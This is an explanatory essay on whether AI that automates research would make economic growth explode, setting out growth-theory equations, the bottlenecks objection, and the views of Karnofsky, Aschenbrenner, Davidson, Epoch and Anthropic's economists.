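# Would automating research make economic growth explode? The argument and the bottlenecks reply

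## The economics the dispute rests on

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. Over long periods it comes mainly from better technology, which comes from research, and until recently research depended on people. A popular argument holds that once AI can do research, discoveries will multiply and growth will become many times faster. Critics answer that an economy needs many different kinds of work, and that the kinds that stay slow, which they call bottlenecks, will hold back total output however fast the others become.

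*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mostly because the experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Both sides of the dispute use much the same equations, which come from growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why output rises over decades and centuries.

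### Growth rates and doubling times

Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. A chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) compares actual US income since 1870 with a line of steady 2% growth. The line fits well, although the Great Depression and the rebound during the Second World War stand out.

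If output grows 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years and is 22% larger after ten. At 30% a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years and reaches almost 14 times its original level after ten.

In this literature, explosive growth means growth about ten times faster than in recent history. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) sets the threshold at 30% a year for world output, which now grows at about 3%. (World output grows faster than the 2% figure because it includes population growth and poorer countries catching up.) *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023) adds the condition that world output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Without this condition, a recovery could count as explosive growth. An economy that shrank by 40% would grow by 67% just by returning to its old size.

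Steady growth of 30% a year would be explosive but still exponential, because the percentage rate would stay the same and every doubling would take equally long. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu write this as dY/dt ~ Y^c, where Y is output, dY/dt is its yearly increase, and c is greater than 1. If c were exactly 1, the yearly increase would stay in proportion to output and growth would be exponential. If c is 2, doubling the economy quadruples the yearly increase, which doubles the percentage rate.

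| | Exponential, 2% a year | Exponential, 30% a year | Hyperbolic (c = 2), starting at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 35 years | 2.6 years | 25 years |
| 2nd doubling | 35 years | 2.6 years | 12.5 years |
| 3rd doubling | 35 years | 2.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 4th doubling | 35 years | 2.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 5th doubling | 35 years | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |
| All later doublings together | no end | no end | 1.6 years |

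In the last column, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years, so the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. No real economy could follow it to that point. The relevant part is the period before that date, when growth passes 30% a year during the fourth doubling.

Hyperbolic growth can be slow, though. An economy that starts at growth rate g reaches infinite output after 1/((c − 1)·g) years. If g is 2% and c is 1.1, that takes 500 years, and growth would not seem unusual for most of them. So proving that a model grows hyperbolically does not show whether explosive growth would arrive in 20 years or in 400.

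Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two types of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is hyperbolic growth as defined above.

An exponential curve fits US economic growth since 1870, while a hyperbolic curve fits estimates of world output over the last 10,000 years. In the figures Davidson uses, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A simple curve through those estimates reaches infinity by 2047. The recent data are much better than the ancient data, and Davidson gives some weight to each.

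### Productivity and ideas

An economy can produce more by using more labour and capital (machines, buildings, software), or by getting more out of the same amounts. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates it by dividing an index of output by an index of labour and capital combined. According to the bureau's table *Productivity, output, and inputs*, the output of private businesses outside farming grew by an average of 2.9% a year from 1987 to 2024, while labour and capital together grew by 2.1%. Growth in TFP made up the remaining 0.8 percentage points, a little over a quarter of output growth.

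Because TFP is whatever remains after the subtraction, it reflects more than inventions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' notes to *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* also list efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses. Hulten's essay *Total Factor Productivity* repeats an old description of TFP as a "measure of our ignorance". For convenience, growth models nonetheless tend to treat it as the level of technology, written as A. This simplification matters for the estimates, discussed later, of how hard research has become, because they rely on TFP data.

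Technology gets special treatment because it consists of ideas, which any number of people can use at once. Economists call ideas nonrival for this reason. Objects are rival, because one person's use of an object keeps others from using it at the same time. The economist Paul Romer put this distinction at the centre of growth theory in 1990, in work that later earned him a Nobel prize. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, compares a computer with the code for a spreadsheet program. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but they can all use code that was written once. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, retells one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy. Sugar, salt and a few cheap minerals, dissolved in water in the right proportions, keep children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration, and any number of families can use the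 recipe at once.

To double a computer factory's production, a firm can build an identical factory across the street, with the same number of workers and machines, and does not need to invent the computer again. Doubling the objects alone therefore doubles output, and if the firm also improves the design, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. In the simplest version, output is A × L, where A is the stock of ideas and L is labour. Doubling L doubles output, and doubling both A and L quadruples it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head, because everyone can use the same ideas.

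### The idea production function

Growth models need a rule for where ideas come from. They treat research as a kind of production, with researchers and existing knowledge going in and new knowledge coming out. The usual rule, called the idea production function, is

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount research adds to it per year. L now stands for research labour only, which Jones writes as R. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers make twice as much progress at λ = 1, but only about 1.4 times as much at λ = 0.5, because some of them pursue the same discoveries.

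The exponent β stands for diminishing returns to research, meaning how much harder the next improvement becomes as past ones accumulate. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology as L^λ / A^β. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β and λ are both 1, then once technology has doubled, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth, and keeping up the old rate takes twice as many. If β is 3 instead, it takes eight times as many. Estimates of β vary a great deal by field. Jones gives about 0.2 for the density of computer chips and about 3 for the US economy as a whole.

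Old discoveries can help researchers make new ones even when β is positive. If β is between 0 and 1, each researcher produces more new ideas as the stock of ideas grows, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate from falling.

For technology to grow at a constant percentage rate, L^λ and A^β have to grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, technology must then grow at λn/β. With λ = 1, β = 0.5 and 1% more researchers every year, that is 2% a year. With a constant number of researchers, technology keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. In models of this type, lasting growth therefore needs an ever larger research workforce, which in the long run has meant a larger population. However, other factors can drive growth for decades. By Jones's accounting, population growth explains only around 20% of US growth since 1950. Most of the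 rest came from more schooling, a better match of people to jobs, and a rising share of people in research, none of which can increase indefinitely.

The algebra allows L to include machines, so a machine that did everything a researcher does would count towards it too. A machine that does only some of a researcher's work is harder to model, so economists break work down into tasks.

### Tasks and how well they replace each other

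A task is one of the distinct pieces of work needed to produce a good or an idea. Tilling the soil is a task in farming, and ordering supplies, running experiments and analysing data are tasks in science. Aghion and colleagues model AI as the latest stage of automation that has gone on for at least 200 years. In their model, people do each task until a machine can do it, and machines do it from then on.

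The share automated, f, is the fraction of tasks that machines do, so full automation means f = 1. As f rises, workers move into the remaining tasks. At f = 0.9, the same number of workers is spread over a tenth of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many workers as when people did everything.

The fraction f counts tasks, not jobs or money, and a small share of the tasks may account for most of the spending. Its meaning also depends on which tasks are listed. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, keep the list fixed and let the methods change, so that farmers till the soil first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Other economists let new tasks appear while machines take over old ones, so f can stay constant through a century of automation.

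How much does output rise when only some tasks improve? That depends on how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, producers who keep costs down will raise the amount of it they use, relative to the other, by σ per cent. The standard formula has the name CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution". With two tasks of equal weight it is

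Y = (½·X₁^ρ + ½·X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

X₁ and X₂ are the amounts done of each task. If a firm's two tasks are designing a product and testing it, and both amounts start at 1, output is also 1. Suppose design then becomes ten times more productive and testing does not change. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and output rises to 1/(½ · 1/10 + ½ · 1), or about 1.8. The formula involves dividing by zero at σ = 0 and σ = 1, so output in those cases is given by the formula's limit, which is the smaller of the two amounts at σ = 0 and the square root of their product at σ = 1.

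| σ | Output when design becomes 10 times more productive | Output when it becomes 1,000 times more productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

At σ = 0 the firm needs design and testing in fixed proportions, so faster design alone does not raise output. At σ = 0.5 faster design helps, but if testing stays the same, output cannot exceed 2 even with infinitely fast design. There is a limit like this for every σ below 1, which is what economists mean when they call every task essential. Charles Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links". At σ = 1 the limit disappears, although output is still zero without any testing. At σ = 2 the firm could produce something even with no testing.

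These figures assume that the work put into each task stays fixed. If the firm can freely move designers to testing, the tenfold improvement multiplies output by 1.8 at σ = 0, 2.3 at σ = 0.5, 3.2 at σ = 1 (as before), and 5.5 at σ = 2. Output at σ = 0.5 still has a ceiling, but it rises from 2 to 4 times the original level.

Much of the dispute over AI and growth is about which row of that table describes the economy. The same question applies to research, because Aghion and colleagues also use the formula there, with research tasks in place of production tasks, and σ need not be the same in research as in the wider economy.

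## The argument that automated research would make growth explode

In its popular form, the argument has four steps:

1. AI will be able to do research.
2. Once one AI system can do research, people can run a great many copies of it.
3. More researchers make proportionally more discoveries each year.
4. More discoveries make output grow faster.

Therefore, growth explodes. But this follows only if nothing else that discovery or production needs stays slow, a premise that people who repeat the argument rarely state.

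Suppose a drug project takes twelve months. Scientists spend nine of them reading, designing and analysing, and three waiting for cells to grow. An AI that did the nine months' work instantly would make the project four times as fast, and a cleverer AI could not improve on that unless it found a way to shorten or avoid the wait. More copies of the AI could run more projects at once, but only if there were enough laboratories.

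### What each step assumes

"Do research" can mean doing some of a researcher's tasks or all of them. Copies of an AI system add up to extra researchers only if the system can do every task. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, makes the weaker claim that AI can do some of them. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 455* that AI now codes well enough to automate a major component of AI research, and that this speeds up the people who work on it. Copying such a system multiplies only the coding. If one hour of work in every ten still needs a person, each human researcher can finish at most ten times as many projects, however many copies there are.

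The step about copying is the least controversial. A company pays to train an AI system once, and each further copy needs only chips and electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain and could replace the average worker at that price, output in their model would grow by more than 30% a year without new discoveries, as long as the economy invested at least a fifth of what it produced. This is because the economy could build workers faster than people can raise them. A growth explosion would therefore not have to come from research. But the calculation assumes AI that can replace workers throughout the economy, which is a much stronger assumption than AI that can do research.

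The claim that discoveries rise in proportion to the number of researchers assumes λ = 1 in the idea production function. If λ were 0.5, a million times as many researchers would still make a thousand times as much progress, an enormous increase. A bigger problem is that, with diminishing returns, a single jump in the number of researchers speeds up growth only temporarily. Growth keeps accelerating only if discoveries lead to more or better AI researchers fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of making new discoveries. Short versions of the argument often leave out this feedback loop.

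Finally, discoveries raise output only when people use them. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), Clark expects AI to keep improving very quickly but to spread through the economy "more slowly" than most people assume.

### From Good's machine to Davidson's probability

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known early version of the argument in a paper that sources date to either 1965 or 1966. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and that there would then be an "intelligence explosion". In his view, the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

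Good's definition already includes full automation of thinking, so no mental tasks are left to automate. However, he does not say how much better each machine would be than the last. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, compare his words with an equation for AI progress and vary how quickly research gets harder. Progress accelerates without limit if research gets easier as AI improves. If research gets harder, the machines still keep improving, as Good said they would, but by a shrinking percentage, and there is no explosion. Good's passage is also only about intelligence, not how much an economy would produce.

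Economists later built models in which machine intelligence speeds up growth. In one that Robin Hanson published in 2001, as summarised by Erdil and Besiroglu, output grows by 4.3% a year before machine intelligence becomes widespread and by around 40% a year afterwards. Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was the first careful attempt to compare many growth models and estimate the probability of explosive growth.

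Davidson argues that world growth accelerated for so long because labour, capital and technology were all "accumulable" for most of history, meaning that a rise in output increased the stock of each. Extra food fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. Around 1900 the link from output to population broke, because richer families began having fewer children. AI that could do people's work would make labour accumulable again, since an economy can spend extra output on building more AI.

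Davidson tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30%. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, that figure assumes that sufficiently advanced AI arrives, so the probability without this assumption would be lower. They themselves give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth both happen by 2100, though they warn against putting much confidence in the number. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Besiroglu calls explosive growth "a probable outcome" of AI that at least matches people in both generality and capability.

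These forecasts are all about AI that can replace people in most or all kinds of work. If AI could do that, even some sceptics agree growth would be fast. In Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, an economist who doubts Davidson's 30% growth figure still accepts that robots with human-level minds and bodies could produce "really rapid growth". There is much more disagreement about what would happen if AI could do most tasks but not all.

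### What Karnofsky argued

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, brought this line of thought to a wide audience in 2021 with *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on the blog Cold Takes. He mainly argues that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity, most likely because advanced AI leads to explosive growth and scientific progress. He distinguishes two senses of "most important" in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. In the first, humans as we know them would stop being the main force in world events during this century. In the second, which he considers less likely but higher-stakes, this century would shape stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years.

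Karnofsky's series introduces the mechanism with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people. Today, more ideas lead to more output, but more output no longer leads to more people. A machine that copied adults cheaply would restore that link. Karnofsky thinks the economy could then double every year or even every month until it ran into physical limits. He addresses diminishing returns only in a footnote, where he says that technological progress speeds up only if the population grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

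Later in the series, AI replaces the copying machine. Karnofsky describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one AI system or many working together. His argument already included a bottleneck, which he used to explain why growth had not exploded. Existing computers do not set off the feedback loop, he writes, because innovation is "ultimately bottlenecked by humans". He gave AI powerful enough to transform the world a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

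In *Weak point in "most important century"*, written after readers responded, Karnofsky named full automation as the weakest part of his case. AI might be able to do only 99% of what scientific progress requires. It might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but fail to get regulatory clearance. Even an AI that could do everything a scientist does might have to wait for results from the real world. In any of these cases, the missing 1% could hold back the rest, and growth would be dramatically lower. Karnofsky judged this objection "about right as stated". He thought people could keep a few tasks, but the set would have to be small and limited.

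The concession also affects the forecasts. Karnofsky had cited surveys asking experts when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. He now pointed out that the experts might have been picturing something slightly weaker, such as AI that is intellectually capable of doing a job but not trusted enough to be given it. Such AI could arrive when the experts predicted and still have a much smaller effect.

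He answers that extreme automation does not have to cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop better and better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that build more computers where energy and metal are plentiful. The computers would run more AI, the panels would power them, and the robots would build more of everything, including more robots. Other work, such as cutting hair and trying court cases, could stay slow. This answer changes the conclusion as well as the premise, because the supply of energy, materials and computing power would explode, but output as statisticians measure it might not. Making each of these products also involves many tasks, so the 99% problem could reappear within each industry.

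Karnofsky acknowledged that he had not spelled out how each activity, including waiting for experiments to finish, could become fast or automatic. He expected further work to support him, partly because the list of activities was limited and partly because of his impression, from many conversations, of who was well informed. He admitted that this was less reliable than a detailed account of which activities AI could automate.

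The four-step argument is therefore a strawman of Karnofsky's position in three ways. Its premise is that AI will "do research", whereas he required AI to do all the human work that research needs. It treats discovery as proportional to the number of researchers, although he allowed for diminishing returns. It also omits the premise about slow tasks, which he identified as his weakest. Still, it is a fair criticism of how well the original series supported its conclusion. Full automation in that series depended on the word "all" in a definition, and Karnofsky conceded in the follow-up post that he had not shown how to achieve it.

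### Aschenbrenner's claim that AI research is enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closer to the simple argument. "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research", he writes in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Davidson and colleagues begin their slides by quoting another passage from the series, in which he says that once models can automate AI research, "that's enough". He argues that robotics, medicine and law might take longer, but the automated researchers would solve the remaining problems themselves.

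He chose AI research because people can do it entirely on computers. A researcher reads papers, thinks of a question, writes code to test it, interprets the result and starts again. By his estimate, the computers available around 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading AI company when he was writing. Algorithms were already improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the same computing power could do roughly three times as much each year. If the automated researchers fitted ten years of this progress into one, algorithms would become 100,000 times more efficient in that year.

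Aschenbrenner expects a million times more research effort to speed up progress only tenfold because AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. He regards this need for computing power as the most important bottleneck. He expects the automated researchers to get at least ten times as much out of each experiment by avoiding bugs, testing ideas at small scale and developing better intuitions about what will work. He also reports his friend James Bradbury's objection that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning yet contribute little to progress at the leading companies, which suggests that computing power matters more than the number of researchers. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on the wrong problems and lack the companies' accumulated know-how, and that they cannot copy themselves or work at 100 times human speed. These differences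 are real, but they do not show how much progress the extra researchers would make with the same chips.

He addresses diminishing returns with what he calls "napkin math". At his trend rate, algorithms become 100 times more efficient in four years, while research effort at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. If the next hundredfold improvement again takes much less than a hundredfold increase in effort, better AI can supply that effort and progress sustains itself. In this calculation he attributes all of the past progress to researchers, though he says experiments also contributed, and the computing power for those was growing too.

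*Situational Awareness* also accounts for unautomated tasks. Aschenbrenner accepts that if AI did 70% of the work, the remaining 30% would soon become the bottleneck, and he expects a "long tail" of difficult tasks even within AI research. In his slower scenario, AI speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027. A year later, it automates more than 90% of the work and at least triples the pace. Full automation and the tenfold acceleration come a year after that. He treats the gap between 90% and 100% as a delay of a few years at most.

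Forethought, a research organisation, simulated a similar speed-up with computing power held constant. According to its paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, AI progress averaged over one year could easily be more than 3 times faster than recently and might be more than 10 times faster, but would not be 30 times faster without a major paradigm shift. These multiples are relative to overall AI progress, half of which Forethought attributes to software, so Aschenbrenner's decade of algorithmic progress in one year would count as 5 times faster, which is within Forethought's range.

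It is less clear whether such a speed-up would feed on itself. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, automating software research alone is enough for an explosion if diminishing returns are as mild as one estimate for several kinds of software implies, but not if they are as steep as the estimate for Stockfish, a chess program. The model also sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between human and AI tasks, at 1, which rules out the ceiling that a task would put on progress if σ were below 1.

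Faster AI research would not automatically make the economy grow faster. Aschenbrenner agrees with economists that slow tasks hold back an economy, and says people might still be getting haircuts as usual while AI research speeds up dramatically. But he predicts that superintelligent AI would solve robotics, speed up the other sciences and run factories without people, which could bring growth of "30%/year and beyond". He expects robotics to delay this by a few years at most, because he thinks the remaining problems are mainly in the software. Regulation and public resistance could hold growth back for longer.

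So "enough" means that automating AI research would eventually lead to the automation of everything else. Aschenbrenner predicts that the slow tasks will not stay slow for long, which is the premise the simple argument leaves out. Supporting that prediction requires evidence about robots, laboratories and laws, which fast progress in algorithms does not provide.

### Growth figures from AI companies

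The heads of AI companies have mostly given lower numbers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the *Wall Street Journal* at Davos in January 2026 that growth of 5% to 10% a year might come with 10% unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*. A higher figure of 10–15% a year is also attributed to him, for example in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, which does not give the assumptions behind it. An economy doubles in about seven years at 10% a year and in about five at 15%. Either rate would be extraordinary for a rich country but well below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

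Some people in the industry expect more. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advised "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s", and adds that Elon Musk endorsed the remark. OODA Loop takes this to mean growth of 100% a year. But the quotation doesn't specify how long each doubling would take, and two doublings within the decade would require growth of only about 15% a year.

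Anthropic's economists have published a model with three scenarios for the United States in 2030. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* gives the results at 2025 prices:

| Scenario | What AI does by 2030 | GDP in 2030 | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Has an effect comparable to the internet's | $34.1 trillion | +1.6% |
| Substantial | Can do half of all knowledge work, though companies do not use it for everything it could do | $36.3 trillion | +8.3% |
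| Extreme | Does nearly all knowledge work by itself | $44.4 trillion | +32.4% |

Growth reaches 15% a year only in the extreme scenario, which assumes that AI systems repeatedly improve themselves and that businesses adopt them rapidly. The figure is not a prediction. The model includes faster discovery of ideas, but most of the extra output does not come from faster research, and Anthropic's technical report describes the effects of faster discovery on growth as "relatively small".

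Clark presented the $44 trillion figure to finance officials in October 2026. According to *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (Report, 2026), he said that science as a whole would speed up in the coming years, and that if GDP grew that much, new industries and inventions would have to have appeared. Clark reverses the simple argument by starting from the growth and inferring the discoveries that must accompany it.

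A result from the research group Epoch AI most directly challenges the need for full automation. In its GATE model of AI and the economy, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated between 50% and 70%. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch's researchers write that they were surprised to find such large effects so early. These numbers come from the model's default settings, not from observation, and they concern tasks across the economy, whereas Karnofsky's 99% concerned scientific and technological progress. Even so, growth in Epoch's model explodes with a third or more of tasks still left to people, while Karnofsky feared that a missing 1% could prevent an explosion.

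## When a research feedback loop speeds up and when it slows down

Whether a few unautomated tasks could prevent an explosion depends partly on how powerful the feedback loop would be without them. The argument for an explosion is strongest when every input to research can grow along with AI, so this section sets bottlenecks aside. There is one historical example of such a loop, driven by people rather than AI.

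### More people, more ideas, more people

For most of history, better ways of growing food led to larger populations rather than lasting gains in income per person. Farmers produced more food, more children survived, and the population grew until income per person fell back near its old level. The larger population then had more ideas, which everyone could use because ideas are nonrival.

In the simplest version of this loop, population grows as fast as technology, and technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. A population twice as large then has twice the growth rate. This is hyperbolic growth with c = 2, so each doubling should take half as long as the one before. The economist Michael Kremer found a pattern much like this in 1993 when he studied the past million years, as Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Davidson, Hadshar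 and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give approximate figures for the past two thousand years:

| Year | World population | Years until it doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | 1,100 |
| 1100 | 400 million | 660 |
| 1760 | 800 million | 140 |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 60 |
| 1960 | 3.2 billion | 40 |
| 2000 | 6.4 billion | – |

The steps are uneven, but on average each doubling took 0.44 times as long as the previous one, close to the predicted half. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The world's population was still finite a month before that date, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) noted at the time.

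The loop broke at the step from output to people, when families in richer countries began having fewer children around 1900. Poorer countries followed later, which is why the doubling after 1960 was still the fastest. If the pattern had continued, world population would have passed 12.8 billion before 2040. It is now a little over 8 billion and grows by less than 1% a year.

Research kept expanding because countries moved a growing share of their people into it, but each researcher achieved less. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb documented this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that a steady rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required far more researchers over time.

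The number of extra researchers needed to sustain growth depends on β, the measure of diminishing returns. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, as estimated for computer chips, an industry with 16 times as many researchers can keep up its old percentage growth until chips are a million times denser. If β is 3, as estimated for the US economy, the same increase sustains that growth only until technology has improved by a factor of 2.5.

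### Turning output into researchers

AI could repair the broken step, because a company can spend its revenue on chips that run AI researchers. Ord writes the research workforce as L = C × A, where C is the computing power devoted to research and A is the efficiency of the AI software. A company can run twice as many AI researchers if it doubles its chips or halves the computing power each researcher needs.

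Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. With a tenfold margin of error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. The estimate depends on expert-level AI costing about as much to run as today's AI.

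Putting L = C × A into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, C^λ · A^(λ−β). Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, made a similar substitution in 1985. With a fixed number of chips, better software speeds up growth by enlarging the workforce and slows it by using up the easier improvements. The size of the first effect depends on λ, and the size of the second depends on β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

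The ratio r has a concrete meaning. If research input keeps doubling, technology doubles r times for each doubling of the input. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill explain why 1 is the dividing line with a system that turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of the output. The two reinvested units make the input grow by 1%. By the time the input has reached 400, growing by another 1% takes four reinvested units, and therefore 40 units of output. If output has more than doubled by then, growth speeds up. If it has less than doubled, growth slows down. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is also greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.)

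Every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the difference λ − β determines how quickly the pace changes. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, the difference is 0.2, r is 1.25, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If β is 1.2 instead, the difference is −0.2, r is 0.83, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The table shows both cases and the borderline between them, assuming the first doubling takes one year.

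| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the 10th doubling | 3.4 months | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| First 10 doublings (about 1,000 times better) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| First 20 doublings (about 1,000,000 times better) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| All doublings | 7.7 years | no end | no end |

The total time in the accelerating case is finite because the times form a geometric series, 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7. In the slowing case, the series has no finite sum.

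However, the speed of progress in any particular decade depends on how long the first doubling takes as well as on r. If the first doubling takes one year, technology becomes a thousand times better in 20 years even when r is 0.83. If it takes 35 years, as it does in an economy growing by 2% a year, the accelerating loop would need 270 years to reach infinity. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also expect r to fall below 1 eventually in any technology, at the latest when the technology nears physical limits, which would make any acceleration the early part of an S-shaped curve.

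### Why the time around the loop matters

In the equations, better software also improves the research workforce instantly. In reality, a company has to train a new AI system, test it and put it to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if it shrinks towards zero. Li and colleagues similarly prove that technology never reaches infinity in a loop with a fixed delay, however short.

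Growth with a fixed delay never reaches infinity, but it can still outpace every exponential. If r is 1.25, then in the long run the total number of doublings rises by a quarter over each delay, so 40 doublings become 50 and then 62.5.

The delay matters most once doublings take about as long as the generation time. Training a leading AI system can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the accelerating column of the table, doublings get that short after the tenth, when software is already a thousand times better. So Ord's objection rules out the infinity, which he doubts anyone in the field expects, but allows a very large acceleration before the delay becomes a serious obstacle. Companies could also shorten the delay by improving an existing system instead of training a new one.

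Ord's other reservation is that A measures efficiency, so a higher A means more AI researchers of the same quality. He therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" instead of an intelligence explosion. He considers the model something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter whenever that was more useful. But nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is equivalent to, and estimates of r depend on that conversion.

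### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

With the stock of chips fixed, any acceleration has to come from software alone. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also consider a loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. They put the chance that a fully automated loop would accelerate at about 50% for software, 65% for chip design, 80% for chip production and 90% for all three together. These are rough guesses that leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

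Chip production has the highest estimated r because it depends least on research. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which already gives an r of 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it. For chip design, past data suggest an r of about 5 when all research inputs are counted. People's work makes up perhaps 60% of those inputs, which lowers r to 3. Better chips also allow more capable AI to be trained, which might double r. The final estimate is lower because chips are approaching physical limits, but it is still comfortably above 1.

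All of this applies to full automation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out what happens when AI does only a share of the tasks in each part of the economy. They call growth explosive if its rate keeps rising, whether or not it has reached 30% a year. Their condition is

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks automated: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research, and f_A in the research that improves technology in the rest of the economy. Each r is the return to research in the corresponding field. The symbol α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − α is the share that goes to workers.

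To see where the terms come from, suppose that the AI workforce grows by 1%, and follow the effects until they return to the AI workforce:

- In software research, machines do f_S of the tasks, so research input rises by f_S per cent and software eventually improves by f_S·r_S per cent. Better software means more AI workers on the same chips.
- In hardware research, chips improve by f_H·r_H per cent in the same way, and better chips also run more AI workers.
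- In production, output rises by f_Y per cent. If the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips, it buys f_Y per cent more of them.
- In general research, technology improves by f_A·r_A per cent. Output rises by more than that, because the economy invests part of the extra output in machines and buildings, which produce still more. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for this.

If the four effects add up to more than 1%, the loop produces a larger increase than the original one, and growth accelerates. Discoveries in one field can therefore make up for diminishing returns in another, and higher output can pay for more research, though a model of software alone includes neither channel.

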